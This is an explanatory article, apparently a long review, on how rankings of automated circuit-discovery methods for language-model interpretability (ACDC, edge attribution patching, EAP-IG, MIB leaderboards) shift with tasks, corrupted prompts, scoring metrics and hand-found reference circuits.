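# How rankings of interpretability methods depend on the tasks and corrupted prompts used

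## What goes into a ranking of interpretability methods

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of this work on language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers identified the first circuits in language models through long manual inspection. More recently, several groups have published algorithms that automate the search, and they rank each new algorithm against older ones to show that it is an improvement.

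Those rankings come from testing methods on a few tasks, each with a fixed way of altering the prompt, and they often change when the tasks or alterations change. Nearly all of the algorithms and scores build on activation patching, which means replacing an activation (a value the model computes on the way to its answer) with its value from another prompt and measuring the change in output.

The models here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A layer usually holds several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so a head in the third layer can receive input from any head or MLP in the first two layers. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the connections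 between them, such as the output of one head feeding another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, has 144 attention heads, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of it with 32,923 edges.

### One sentence and one patch

The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a sentence mentions two names and repeats one, and the model has to supply the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should be completed with "Mary". This is the clean prompt, the one on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt, which many papers call the counterfactual input, is an altered version that supplies the replacement activations. Nanda's corrupted prompt changes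 only the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct answer becomes "John".

The score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next token (a word or a piece of one) before it converts the scores to probabilities, and Nanda subtracts the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary" on both prompts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the difference is 4 on the clean run and −4 on the corrupted run. On the clean run, the model then gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John", since e⁴ ≈ 55. The researcher stores the output of every component during the corrupted run, then runs the clean prompt again and patches one attention head by replacing its output with the stored value before the later layers run. If the difference drops from 4 to 1, patching that head has moved the output by 3 of the 8 logits that separate the two runs. If it stays at 4,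 either the head carries nothing that both distinguishes the prompts and matters for the answer, or another head has compensated. When the researcher patches an edge instead, only one later component receives the stored value, and all the others still receive the clean one.

The two prompts are nearly identical on purpose. A sentence like this activates many circuits at once, and most of them work the same way whichever name is repeated. According to the LessWrong post *how to think about activation patching*, a pair that differs only in the repeated name controls for the shared circuits and isolates the one of interest. However, patching cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about the country each one leads. Patching finds components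 that process the person but misses any that only represent that the answer is a country.

The direction of patching also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests which parts the behaviour needs, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the results can disagree. If component C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupt. If either A or B is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. Circuit methods mostly use noising, so a head with a good backup can appear unimportant in their results.

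### The tasks

Conmy and colleagues compared methods on IOI, two other language tasks (greater-than and docstring), and some toy models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that combines IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The table gives one pair of prompts for each of the five tasks that come up most. The corrupted prompts for greater-than and docstring, and both multiple-choice prompts, are made-up examples that follow the published patterns.

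| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Usual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (Mary) | The same, but Bob gives the bag (no right answer) | GPT-2 Small; also Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" (18 or any higher ending) | "The war lasted from 1501 to 15" (almost any ending fits) | GPT-2 Small |
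| Docstring | A Python function with arguments `files, obj, state, size, shape, option`; its documentation covers `state` and `size`, then breaks off at `:param` (shape) | The same layout with random names in both the function and its documentation | A four-layer, attention-only transformer |
| Two-digit arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" (91) | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" (71) | Llama-3.1 8B |
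| Multiple choice | "A plum is purple. What color is a plum? A. gray B. purple C. white D. black" (B) | The same question with purple moved to C (C) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |

Most of these tasks use a logit difference as the score. Greater-than has many right answers, so its score is the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of endings up to 17.

Not every model can be used for every task. The docstring model has no MLPs, and its graph has 1,377 edges, compared with 32,923 for GPT-2 Small. If a method does well on docstring and poorly on IOI, the difference may therefore come from the model rather than the task. Mueller and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy at 6% on multiple choice and zero on addition, so there is little point in looking for its circuits for these harder tasks. They also left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic comparison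 because these models split numbers into separate digits, so the answer is often more than one token long.

Both groups corrupt IOI with what they call ABC prompts, but their prompts differ. In Mueller and colleagues' version, the first two names stay the same and a third person hands over the object, as in the table. In Conmy and colleagues' example, all the names are new. John and Mary become Alice and Bob, and Charlie hands over the object. Changing all the names also disturbs components that only record who is in the sentence.

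### The methods

Exact edge patching is the experiment described above, repeated for every edge. For the edge from component u to component v it computes

effect(u→v) = m(clean run with the edge patched) − m(clean run),

where m is the task's score, and it keeps the edges with the largest effects. Every edge costs a forward pass, which is one run of the model. Mueller and colleagues could afford this on only three of the eleven pairings of task and model in their main comparison of language models.

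ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, prunes as it goes. It begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, and at each edge it tries substituting the corrupted activation. By default it tracks KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they drift apart. Write G for the full model and H for what remains of the graph. ACDC deletes an edge for good when

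KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

so a higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Each decision depends on the deletions before it, and in one of their experiments Conmy and colleagues found that the order of visiting the edges affected the result.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those patches with one gradient estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the score as a straight line in each activation:

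EAP(u→v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

Here aᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, a′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∂m/∂aᵥ is the slope of the score with respect to the input of v, measured on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients) produce an estimate for every edge at once. The method averages these estimates over many pairs of prompts, sorts the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k. KL divergence cannot serve as m because it is at its minimum on the clean run, where every slope is zero. A comparison of EAP and ACDC can therefore reflect a difference in objective as well as in method, unless the researchers also run ACDC on the task's own score, as Syed and colleagues did.

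The straight line is often a poor fit. On docstring, Syed and colleagues plotted EAP's estimates against the exact effects and got an R² of 0.27, which means that the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) tries to repair this by taking the slope at Z points between the corrupted and the clean state and averaging:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂aᵥ, with the sum over z = 1, …, Z

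The two versions that Mueller and colleagues tested differ in what they move along the path. EAP-IG-inputs blends the input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words of the prompt. At step z the model receives e′ + (z/Z)(e − e′), where e′ is the corrupted embedding and e the clean one, and it computes everything downstream by itself. EAP-IG-activations blends the internal activations, a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′), and has to do so separately for each layer. With Z = 5, their setting, the first version needs a handful of passes and the second needs that many for every layer. (Mueller and colleagues start the sum at z = 0 and write the difference as clean minus corrupted, so that a positive score marks an edge that helps the task.)

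Node-level attribution makes the same estimate for a whole component or a single neuron, using the slope at the component's output. HISP, a pruning method in the older comparisons, is almost the same calculation. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, which puts these methods at a disadvantage whenever a score rewards small circuits.

Learned masks give every component or edge an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 keeps the clean activation, 0 substitutes the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent tunes the weights to preserve the model's behaviour, with a penalty for each part that stays in. Subnetwork probing does this for components, and uniform gradient sampling (UGS) does it for edges. Unlike patching edges one at a time, learning a mask can account for how they act together. It also takes a lot of memory, and UGS did not fit on an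 80-gigabyte graphics processor for the larger models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

### The scores

If a reference circuit exists, finding a circuit becomes a classification problem, with each edge either in the reference or out of it. The reference can come from earlier manual work, or from a small model that researchers have trained to contain a known circuit. Two rates describe the result:

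true-positive rate (TPR) = reference edges found ÷ all reference edges

false-positive rate (FPR) = other edges found ÷ all other edges

Loosening a method's threshold includes more edges, which raises both the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR). It equals 1 when every reference edge ranks above every other edge, and about 0.5 for a random order. Even a low FPR can mean many extra edges, because most of the graph lies outside the reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit for IOI has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph, so an FPR of 1% adds about 320 edges that aren't in it. Computing AUC also requires treating the reference circuit as correct, but Conmy and colleagues warn that the circuits found by hand probably include superfluous edges and leave out important ones.

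Faithfulness needs no reference. It is the share of the model's task behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is in its corrupted state. Mueller and colleagues define it for a circuit C in a model N as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 4.11 for GPT-2 Small on IOI and 3.24 for the hand-found circuit. With all edges patched, the model in effect reads only about Alice, Bob and Charlie, so its preference between John and Mary should be near zero. On that assumption the circuit's faithfulness is 3.24 ÷ 4.11, or about 0.79. The value can go above 1, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model.

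A single value of f also depends on how large the circuit is. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. Writing Cₖ for the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how much task performance a circuit retains, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit departs from the full model, and lower is better. An f of 1.5 therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. For this reason, the researchers build circuits from the most positive edges for CPR and from the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD, so a method's circuits can differ between the two rankings.

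Both integrals run over k on a linear scale, which gives large circuits most of the weight because the range from 20% to 100% of the edges makes up four-fifths of the axis. For IOI, random circuits in GPT-2 Small score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, as they would if f were 0 at every size up to half the edges and 1 for the complete model. Differences in size between small circuits have little effect on the scores. If one method's circuits jump from f = 0 to f = 1 at 1% of the edges and another's at 5%, their CMD values are roughly 0.01 and 0.03. This small gap understates how much a fivefold difference in size matters to anyone who hopes to read the circuit afterwards.

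### The choices behind a ranking

Each number in a ranking of interpretability methods belongs to a cell, which pairs one task with one model. Mueller and colleagues' main comparison of language models has eleven cells, counting the easy and challenging halves of ARC separately. Four of the cells use IOI and only one uses arithmetic, so a plain average over cells gives IOI four times the weight of arithmetic.

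Within a cell, researchers still have to choose the corruption distribution, which is the rule for drawing corrupted prompts given the clean prompts. This choice partly defines the task, since a model that must prefer Mary to John faces a different problem from one that must prefer Mary to a random name. Mueller and colleagues supply eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt, seven of each arithmetic prompt and nine of each multiple-choice prompt. Their circuit comparison uses one of the eight for IOI and mainly one of the seven for arithmetic.

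A ranking also depends on the sample of prompts. Conmy and colleagues ran IOI on 50 sentences, all from one template, and greater-than on 100 prompts. Mueller and colleagues' public test set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for multiple choice, so each multiple-choice prompt counts for 2% of the average.

The last factor is the random seed. Training a UGS mask involves random draws, so two runs on the same prompts can produce different circuits. EAP has no such randomness and should return the same scores whenever it is given the same prompt pairs, so repeating it with a new seed is informative only if the seed also selects new prompts. Because "run" can mean a repetition with either a new seed or a new sample of prompts, a spread of results is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which they varied. Mueller and colleagues average their random baseline over three seeds, but for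 the actual methods their main table has one figure per cell and no spread.

A ranking can fix any of these choices or average over it. Averaging over four tasks gives one order for the four combined. Rank stability is how well the order of the methods holds when the tasks, corruptions, models or runs change. A ranking that fixes one of these choices cannot measure stability to changes in it. For example, a ranking that uses only one corruption does not show how the methods would rank under another.

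## Comparisons with circuits found by hand

Researchers first ranked automated methods by how well they recovered circuits that earlier teams had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues established this approach in 2023, and several later methods have been tested the same way, usually on IOI and greater-than, but the rankings were unstable from the start.

### Five tasks and three methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing (SP) and HISP on five tasks. Three were IOI, greater-than and docstring. The other two came from tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. One program computes, at each position in a list, the share of items so far that are "x". The other reverses a list. Because the compiler determines which connections the model uses (10 edges for the proportion program and 15 for the reversal program), these are the only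 two tasks whose correct circuits are known exactly.

Each method's score was the AUC of its curve. The points on each curve were joined pessimistically, with TPR staying at its lower value until the next point. With few points, this can push the AUC well below 0.5.

They also repeated the comparison using either KL divergence or the task's own score as the objective, and replacing activations with either those from corrupted prompts or zeros. KL divergence doesn't apply to the tracr models because they don't output probabilities. The table gives the AUC for edges, with the best method under each kind of replacement in bold.

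| Task | Objective | ACDC, corrupted | SP, corrupted | HISP, corrupted | ACDC, zeros | SP, zeros | HISP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | **0.869** | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | **0.792** |
| Greater-than | KL | **0.853** | 0.806 | 0.693 | **0.701** | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | KL | **0.982** | 0.937 | 0.805 | **0.906** | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| IOI | Task score | 0.589 | 0.707 | **0.836** | 0.447 | 0.393 | **0.836** |
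| Greater-than | Task score | 0.461 | **0.812** | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.639 | **0.706** |
| Docstring | Task score | **0.972** | 0.942 | 0.821 | **0.929** | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Tracr proportion | Task score | **0.679** | 0.525 | **0.679** | **1.000** | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr reverse | Task score | 0.200 | 0.193 | **0.577** | **1.000** | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, the setting Conmy and colleagues recommend, ACDC leads on all three language tasks. With the task's own score, ACDC still leads on docstring but falls to last on the other two, where HISP leads on IOI and SP leads on greater-than. IOI and greater-than both use GPT-2 Small, so a difference between models can't explain why they have different winners.

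Part of the reason is that maximising the task's score can produce a circuit that scores higher than the full model. On IOI, maximising logit difference favours dropping the circuit's "negative" heads, which push the model away from the right name, and ACDC never recovered them with that objective. Some circuits from these runs had logit differences above 15 on IOI, compared with 4.11 for the full GPT-2 Small, so they are poor descriptions of how the model works.

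The tracr results depend even more on the replacement. With activations from another list, ACDC scores 0.679 and 0.200 on the two circuits. With zeros, it recovers both perfectly at any threshold above zero. This is probably because an unused connection in a compiled model carries exactly zero, so replacing it with zero changes nothing and ACDC can safely delete it. Another list from the same dataset is a weaker test because patching misses any values that the two lists share. Conmy and colleagues had already found this problem with positions, and had to randomise the position information in the corrupted lists because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position.

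Whether zeros work better than corrupted activations depends on the task. On greater-than with KL divergence, SP's AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.163 when zeros replaced the corrupted activations. On docstring, ACDC with zeros returned 177 edges instead of 98 at the same threshold, and the circuit's KL divergence from the full model rose from 0.67 to 3.35. But on induction, a sixth task in which a small transformer continues a sequence it has already seen, all three methods generally found better circuits with zeros. Conmy and colleagues had no firm explanation for this, but suggest that zeros may disrupt negative components more.

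Like EAP, HISP relies on slopes that are all zero for KL divergence, so it isn't clear what its rankings in the KL rows are based on. Its task-score results are identical to three decimals under both kinds of replacement on all five tasks, even though Conmy and colleagues give different formulas for the two. Either both formulas ordered the components the same way, which would be surprising, or the same scores went into both HISP columns. Either way, the table is weak evidence that HISP is robust to the corruption.

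SP and HISP choose whole components, and the edge comparison counts every edge between two chosen components as part of the circuit. This favours ACDC, which chooses edges individually. Conmy and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using nodes instead of edges. ACDC still leads on the three language tasks in the recommended setting, with 0.880 on IOI, 0.890 on greater-than and 0.950 on docstring. With the task's own score and corrupted prompts, SP now leads on all three, though only by 0.941 to 0.938 over ACDC on docstring. HISP leads on both tracr tasks in that setting.

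The tables contain 32 comparisons of the three methods, covering edges and nodes, both objectives and both kinds of replacement. ACDC does best in 14, HISP in 11 and SP in 4, and the other 3 are ties. ACDC wins all 6 comparisons in the recommended setting but only 8 of the other 26.

In the main text, Conmy and colleagues call ACDC the best algorithm overall because it has the highest AUC on IOI, greater-than and tracr reverse. But in their table, HISP beats ACDC by a wide margin on tracr reverse when the replacement activations come from corrupted inputs. The results better support their more cautious statement in the appendix that the variability across tasks and the large number of design choices rule out general conclusions about which method is best.

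### An average over three tasks

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with two versions of ACDC on IOI, docstring and greater-than. One version used KL divergence and the other used the task's own score. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

The abstract bases its claim on the average AUC over the three tasks. With so few tasks, a large win on one can hide a loss on another. Counting wins doesn't help much either, because one of the two methods has to win at least two of the three tasks unless there are ties. The body of the paper gives a different reason for preferring EAP, which is that it is competitive with ACDC and uses far less compute. That is a good reason to use it, but a weaker claim than the one in the title.

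Syed and colleagues also conclude that EAP beats all previous methods, including HISP and SP, which they did not run. They reason that EAP beats ACDC, which had already beaten the other two. But ACDC's wins on all the language tasks were measured with KL divergence, which EAP cannot use. With the task scores that EAP does use, HISP beat ACDC on both IOI and greater-than in the edge comparison. HISP is also the older method closest to EAP, but it scores components, so comparing the two would show how much EAP gains by scoring edges.

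EAP's success is also surprising because its scores match activation patching poorly on docstring. AUC doesn't penalise this, because it measures only how well the scores rank the reference edges above the others. On IOI, EAP gives large scores to edges from the name movers, the heads that write the answer to the output, and from the negative heads that oppose them. Its scores for edges from several earlier groups of heads, such as the ones that detect the repeated name, centre on zero. EAP's AUC on a task may therefore depend on how much of the hand-found circuit is close to the output.

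In a follow-up experiment, Syed and colleagues ran EAP and then ran ACDC on the edges it kept. The combination matched the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work. However, they tested it only on the docstring task, where the model is small enough that ACDC takes little compute.

### Newer methods on the same tasks

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, got different winners on two tasks in a single model. Their method needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. It mixes each component's activation h with random noise ε,

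ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε,

and learns the weight λ for all components together. The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation. Training keeps the output close to that of the full model while penalising the information that gets through, and the components that keep the highest λ form the circuit. On GPT-2 Small, IBCircuit recovers the heads of the hand-found IOI circuit better than ACDC, SP and attribution patching do. On greater-than it loses to ACDC.

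Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder to learn because it has many right answers, whereas IOI has one. This is possible, but the training objective compares whole output distributions without using a right answer. Their edge results are also evidence against this explanation. When they ranked edges by how well the circuit preserved the model's behaviour, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks, and on greater-than it did well even with very few edges. The difficulty may instead arise because their node version ranks only attention heads, while the team that found the greater-than circuit attributed the comparison of numbers to late MLPs. It's hard to choose between these explanations without a third task. Bian and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that IBCircuit finds more faithful and smaller circuits on both tasks, for nodes as well as edges, although it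 also trails ACDC in preserving behaviour on greater-than when the circuit has few nodes.

The largest disagreement concerns contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a remainder, then carries both forward through the layers without using gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 97% for recovering the heads of the hand-found circuits on IOI, greater-than and docstring, ahead of ACDC and EAP. Two years later, another team ran its own implementation of CD-T on IOI and found none of the published heads among the top-ranked components.

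*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library called CircuitKIT and checks six of its algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small, using one random seed and 256 prompts for discovery. One of them, EAP-GP, is a version of EAP-IG that adapts its path to the model instead of following a straight line. The table gives faithfulness with two kinds of replacement and how many of the 15 reference heads are among each method's top 15 components. The counts follow from the paper's reported recall.

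| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted | Faithfulness, zeros | Reference heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 140 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 3,322 |

CD-T ranks first on faithfulness under zero ablation but last on overlap with the hand-found circuit. EAP-GP finds the most attention heads from that circuit but ranks second to last on the same faithfulness score. The task and model are the same in these comparisons, so the reversals come only from the choice of score.

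The results for CD-T conflict partly because the two teams ranked different components. Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, whereas Seth and colleagues ranked heads and MLPs together. In the combined ranking, twelve of CD-T's top fifteen components were MLPs and the other three were heads outside the reference. The full AUC also depends on the whole ranking, while a top-15 count depends only on the first fifteen places. The two implementations may also differ, so Seth and colleagues' result doesn't refute the 97%, but it does show that a small change in protocol can move a method from the top of a comparison to the bottom.

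ACDC's last place has a similar explanation. Seth and colleagues required every method to return the same number of nodes, and they attribute ACDC's result to converting its edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to the search itself. They removed only 30% of the nodes, so the circuits with perfect faithfulness scores contain most of the model.

They do not present these results as a general ranking, and IOI is the only task on which they compared all six methods. For greater-than, they ran only EAP-IG, across six models. To check EAP-IG for sampling noise, they compared the circuits it found in GPT-2 Small from three different samples of prompts. The average Jaccard index (the nodes that two circuits share divided by the nodes found in either) was 0.80 on IOI and 0.92 on greater-than. Two random selections of 70% of the nodes would have an index of about 0.54. There is no similar figure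 for the other five methods, so it's unclear how many of the differences in the table would remain with a second sample of prompts.

### Problems with the answer key

All of these comparisons except the tracr ones use a circuit found by people as the correct answer. Syed and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, are concerned that such circuits contain errors. These errors reflect the choices of the people who found each circuit and of those who later converted it into a list of edges, so they don't just add random noise that makes all methods look somewhat worse.

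On the Docstring task, a method can lose AUC for correctly including edges that the reference circuit lacks. The original team tested a set of eight heads and suggested which connections between them mattered, but had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues turned those suggestions into a reference circuit of 37 edges. Its average logit difference was −1.6, meaning that on average it gave the wrong argument a higher logit than the right one, whereas the full model scores 0.48. An ACDC circuit with 98 edges scored 0.32 and was also closer to the full model's output distribution, yet at least 61 of its edges count as false positives when measured against the reference. ACDC also found a head that the original team had left out and later added to improve the circuit's performance.

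The lists of edges for the other two language tasks also involved judgement. The IOI circuit consists of groups of heads with arrows between the groups. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which produced 1,041 edges that nobody had tested individually. The published greater-than circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of certain heads, which determine where those heads attend. These connections would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs, which left 262 edges.

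Teams also differ on which heads belong to the published circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 26 heads in the IOI circuit, while Seth and colleagues use 15, so including the same head can count as correct in one comparison and as an error in the other.

The reference circuits also depend on the corrupted prompts. Researchers found these circuits by patching with particular prompts, and Conmy and colleagues reused the original corrupted prompts where they could. This makes the comparison consistent, but it favors any method whose replacement activations resemble those used to find the reference. When zeros replace the corrupted activations, ACDC's AUC on IOI falls from 0.869 to 0.539. ACDC may have found a worse circuit, or it may have found a reasonable answer to a different question, and an AUC against a fixed reference can't distinguish the two. On the tracr tasks, where the reference doesn't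 come from patching, zeros were the better choice.

Finally, the model often changes along with the task. Docstring has its own small model, and the tracr models are tiny and aren't trained on data. The reference circuits also range from 10 to 1,041 edges. ACDC does best on docstring among the language tasks, but we can't tell from these results whether that is because of the task, the small model or the small reference circuit. Only IOI and greater-than can be compared within one model, and two tasks are too few to establish what kind of task suits which method.

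### What has replaced these comparisons

These results are now mainly of historical interest as rankings. One replacement is InterpBench, which Seth and colleagues list among the existing benchmarks. It still compares methods' results with a reference circuit, but it uses semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known exactly. However, such models may not resemble ordinary language models, as tracr's sensitivity to zeros suggests.

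Other researchers use tasks with known circuits but don't score methods by their overlap with those circuits. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) uses IOI and a task of completing three-letter acronyms because earlier work had already mapped both circuits in GPT-2. Its main comparison removes each method's circuit from the model and measures how far accuracy falls, so a larger drop is better. Averaged over three runs, node attribution without integrated gradients produced a drop of 12.7% on IOI and 0.2% on acronyms. With integrated gradients, the drops were 0.2% and 2.0%, so the two methods ranked in the opposite order on each task. However, the method with the larger drop also had the larger circuit on each task (48 nodes against 38 on IOI, and about 50 against 37 on acronyms), so the reversal may be due more to the number of nodes removed than to which nodes they were.

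For current methods, the most useful comparison is the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, whose main scores, CPR and CMD, need no hand-found circuit.

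## Leaderboards that score faithfulness on several tasks

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because most papers on circuit methods tested only one or two tasks in one or two models, often with their own measures. MIB has one track for circuit methods and another for methods that look for single variables inside a model. The circuit track fixes the tasks, models, corrupted prompts and scores, so new methods can be compared directly with earlier ones. The results show that many pairs of methods change order from one task or model to another.

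### How the circuit track works

Two of the four tasks, IOI and arithmetic, were already standard. Mueller and colleagues added multiple choice and ARC because hardly anyone had studied them. They reasoned that researchers who keep working on the same tasks may only be getting better at those tasks.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives 75% accuracy as the cut-off for including a model on a task, and Qwen-2.5 just misses it on ARC (Easy) with 73%. Llama-3.1 gets only 71% on IOI, but it always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so its errors come from prompts where it ranks some other word above both. Among the eleven model-task pairs, only IOI has all four models and only Llama-3.1 has every task, so most of MIB's evidence about changes between tasks comes from Llama-3.1.

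Each task has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, and two test sets, one public and one private. The training sets range from 110 prompts for multiple choice to 34,400 for addition. For IOI, the private test set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Every prompt comes with a fixed set of corrupted versions.

Researchers enter by uploading either nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges, or a score for every edge or node. The organisers then compute CPR and CMD on the private set. The leaderboard shows a plain average over the cells and a second average taken after mapping each score to between 0 and 1, so that no single cell dominates.

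Testing every method with the same corrupted prompts makes the leaderboard's rows comparable, but it also helps methods that use those prompts to find circuits. MIB includes a version of EAP that replaces activations with their average over the dataset, rather than with activations from corrupted prompts. The organisers still test its circuits with corrupted prompts, and its CMD is worse than ordinary EAP's in all eleven cells. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because ordinary EAP finds its circuits under nearly the same conditions as the test.

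### The scores

The table gives CMD and then CPR for the main methods on the public test set. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better. NAP-IG is node-level attribution with integrated gradients, which scores single neurons. IFR (information flow routes) keeps an edge when the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, so it needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. A dash means no result.

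| Task and model | Random | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP-IG | IFR | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.03 / 0.97 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 0.98 |
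| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 / 0.30 | – | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.26 / 1.52 | 0.75 / 0.25 | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 / 0.25 | – | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.09 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 / 0.25 | – | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 0.89 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
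| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 / 0.32 | – | 0.08 / 1.49 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.07 / 1.57 | 0.29 / 1.71 | 0.62 / 0.38 | – |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 / 0.26 | – | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.48 / 0.52 | – |
| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | 0.68 / 0.32 | – | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.04 / 1.70 | 0.28 / 1.53 | 0.66 / 0.34 | – |
| ARC (Easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 / 0.26 | – | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.36 | – |
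| ARC (Challenge), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 / 0.25 | – | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.24 | – |

EAP and both versions of EAP-IG have a lower CMD than random circuits in every cell, usually by a wide margin. They also have a lower CMD than NAP-IG in every cell, though MIB's way of counting nodes explains part of that gap. Both results hold on the private set too.

CPR is less dependable. On IOI in Qwen, EAP has a CPR of 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 of random circuits, even though its CMD is far better than random.

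Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average on both scores. On CPR, it beats plain EAP in all eleven cells. On CMD, it beats plain EAP in four, ties in four and loses in three. All three losses are on questions with lettered answers, so a researcher who compared the two methods only on IOI and arithmetic would not see EAP win.

### Exact patching on IOI

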